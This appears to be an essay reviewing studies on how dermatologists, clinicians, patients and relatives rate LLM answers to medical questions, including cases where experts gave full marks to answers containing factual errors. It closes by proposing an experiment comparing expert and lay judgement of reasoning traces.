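In *Evaluating Generative AI Large Language Models for Urticaria Management*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o 12 questions in Chinese about urticaria, or hives. Then 29 dermatologists and 38 patients and healthy volunteers scored the answers from 0 ("awful") to 3 ("excellent") without knowing which model had written them. Seventeen of the dermatologists were 25 or younger, so many were probably still in training.

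The two groups scored different qualities, and simplicity is the only one for which the paper reports scores from both.

| Simplicity scores | Dermatologists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| R1's answers: top mark | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o's answers: top mark | 39.4% | 55.0% |
| R1's answers: one of the two lowest marks | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o's answers: one of the two lowest marks | 11.5% | 22.6% |

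Both groups found R1's answers simpler than GPT-4o's, probably in part because they were shorter for 11 of the 12 questions. According to the paper's text, they were shorter for all 12, but its table lists R1's answer on the causes of hives at 1,098 words and GPT-4o's at 574. The people without medical training gave more top marks than the dermatologists did and, for GPT-4o, twice as many low ones. Doctors who want to know whether patients can follow an answer should probably ask patients, since the dermatologists noticed fewer of the difficult answers.

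The paper reports accuracy scores only from the dermatologists, and these are the more worrying result. Yang and colleagues compared the answers with clinical guidelines and found what they call obvious mistakes in three of GPT-4o's. In one, GPT-4o described omalizumab, a standard drug for chronic hives, as acting on interleukin-5, an immune signal. The drug blocks a type of antibody called IgE. The dermatologists' median accuracy score for each of the three answers was 3, the highest possible, so at least 15 of the 29 gave each faulty answer full marks. The team found no obvious mistakes in R1's answers to the same questions, and those answers had the same median score.

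The dermatologists may have noticed the slips and considered them minor, since a score covers a whole answer of several hundred words. They may also have been tired, because each had to give 144 scores. The team's judgement about errors is also questionable, because it counted antihistamines as a mistake in GPT-4o's answer about what to try when omalizumab fails, but R1's answer also lists "other antihistamines".

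The study can't show whether lay readers would have scored the faulty answers differently. It suggests that specialists who rate answers in bulk, without having to act on them, can miss errors in their own field.

### New mothers, relatives and clinicians

In two other Chinese studies, the lay readers had a personal interest in the answers. In *Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026), 120 women who had given birth within the previous six weeks each asked three related questions, for example about their wound or breastfeeding. Each woman then rated the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 without knowing which was which, and three clinicians with more than 15 years' experience rated the same sets of answers.

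The female patients and the clinicians both preferred ChatGPT to DeepSeek overall. The patients found ChatGPT's answers more satisfactory and more useful. The clinicians scored them higher for correctness, completeness, helpfulness and safety, but found DeepSeek's easier to read.

This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the women could recognise a dangerous answer. Two groups can prefer the same model on average and still disagree about which of its answers are bad. A woman whose answers from ChatGPT left out a warning sign may have been as satisfied as the other women. To find out, one would have to check whether the women disliked the same sets of answers that clinicians scored as unsafe. Each woman also rated three answers together, so one bad answer among two good ones might hardly have affected her score.

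Experts and lay readers had different preferences in an intensive-care study. In *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals’ Q&A capabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 and one clinician each answered 30 questions that relatives of critically ill patients often ask. Two intensive-care physicians and actors trained to play relatives scored the answers for accuracy, safety, completeness and clarity. Another 600 people, all relatives of intensive-care patients, rated their satisfaction with the answers. None of the raters knew who had written which answer.

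| | DeepSeek | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy | 15 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for safety | 17 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Relatives who were satisfied | 66.7% | 43.3% |

The physicians and actors found no real difference in accuracy or safety, but the relatives clearly preferred DeepSeek, presumably because its answers were more complete and clearer, as the physicians and actors also judged. Two-thirds of the relatives were satisfied with a set of answers, only half of which had scored well for accuracy.

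The relatives can't fairly be blamed for this, because they were asked how satisfied they were rather than whether the answers were accurate, and clear explanations are worth having. The physicians' view is uncertain because the paper reports one score for the physicians and actors together, and a single clinician wrote all the human answers. But a hospital that chose a system by its satisfaction scores would learn very little about whether its answers were correct.

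### Experts and lay readers with the same trace

These medical studies all used finished answers, but *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) used the models' reasoning. It tested whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer, and whether people also find such reasoning better. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare ranked the reasoning of the same several models on ten medical calculation problems from most to least understandable.

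A computer scientist can judge whether a calculation is easy to follow about as well as a clinician can. The clinician would be better at judging other things, such as whether the model had chosen the right formula for the patient. Fifteen people would also be too few to compare the two professions usefully.

Two brief searches of research preprints found no experiment in which experts and lay readers saw the same reasoning traces and decided which answers to accept, though one may exist. Palod and colleagues' method could be used for this with a few changes. Engineers could judge the same eight answers as the high-school graduates, with everyone giving their own answer first. The problems would have to be too hard for most of the engineers to solve in the time available. Lim and colleagues compared six formats for reasoning and point out that a trace can be accurate and detailed but still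 make an error hard to locate. Readers should therefore also mark the step they think is wrong, which would show whether an engineer who rejected an answer had found the mistake or was only suspicious. With four wrong answers per person, it would take about 100 engineers and 100 lay readers to detect a 10-point difference in over-reliance, and more if each person's judgements were correlated.
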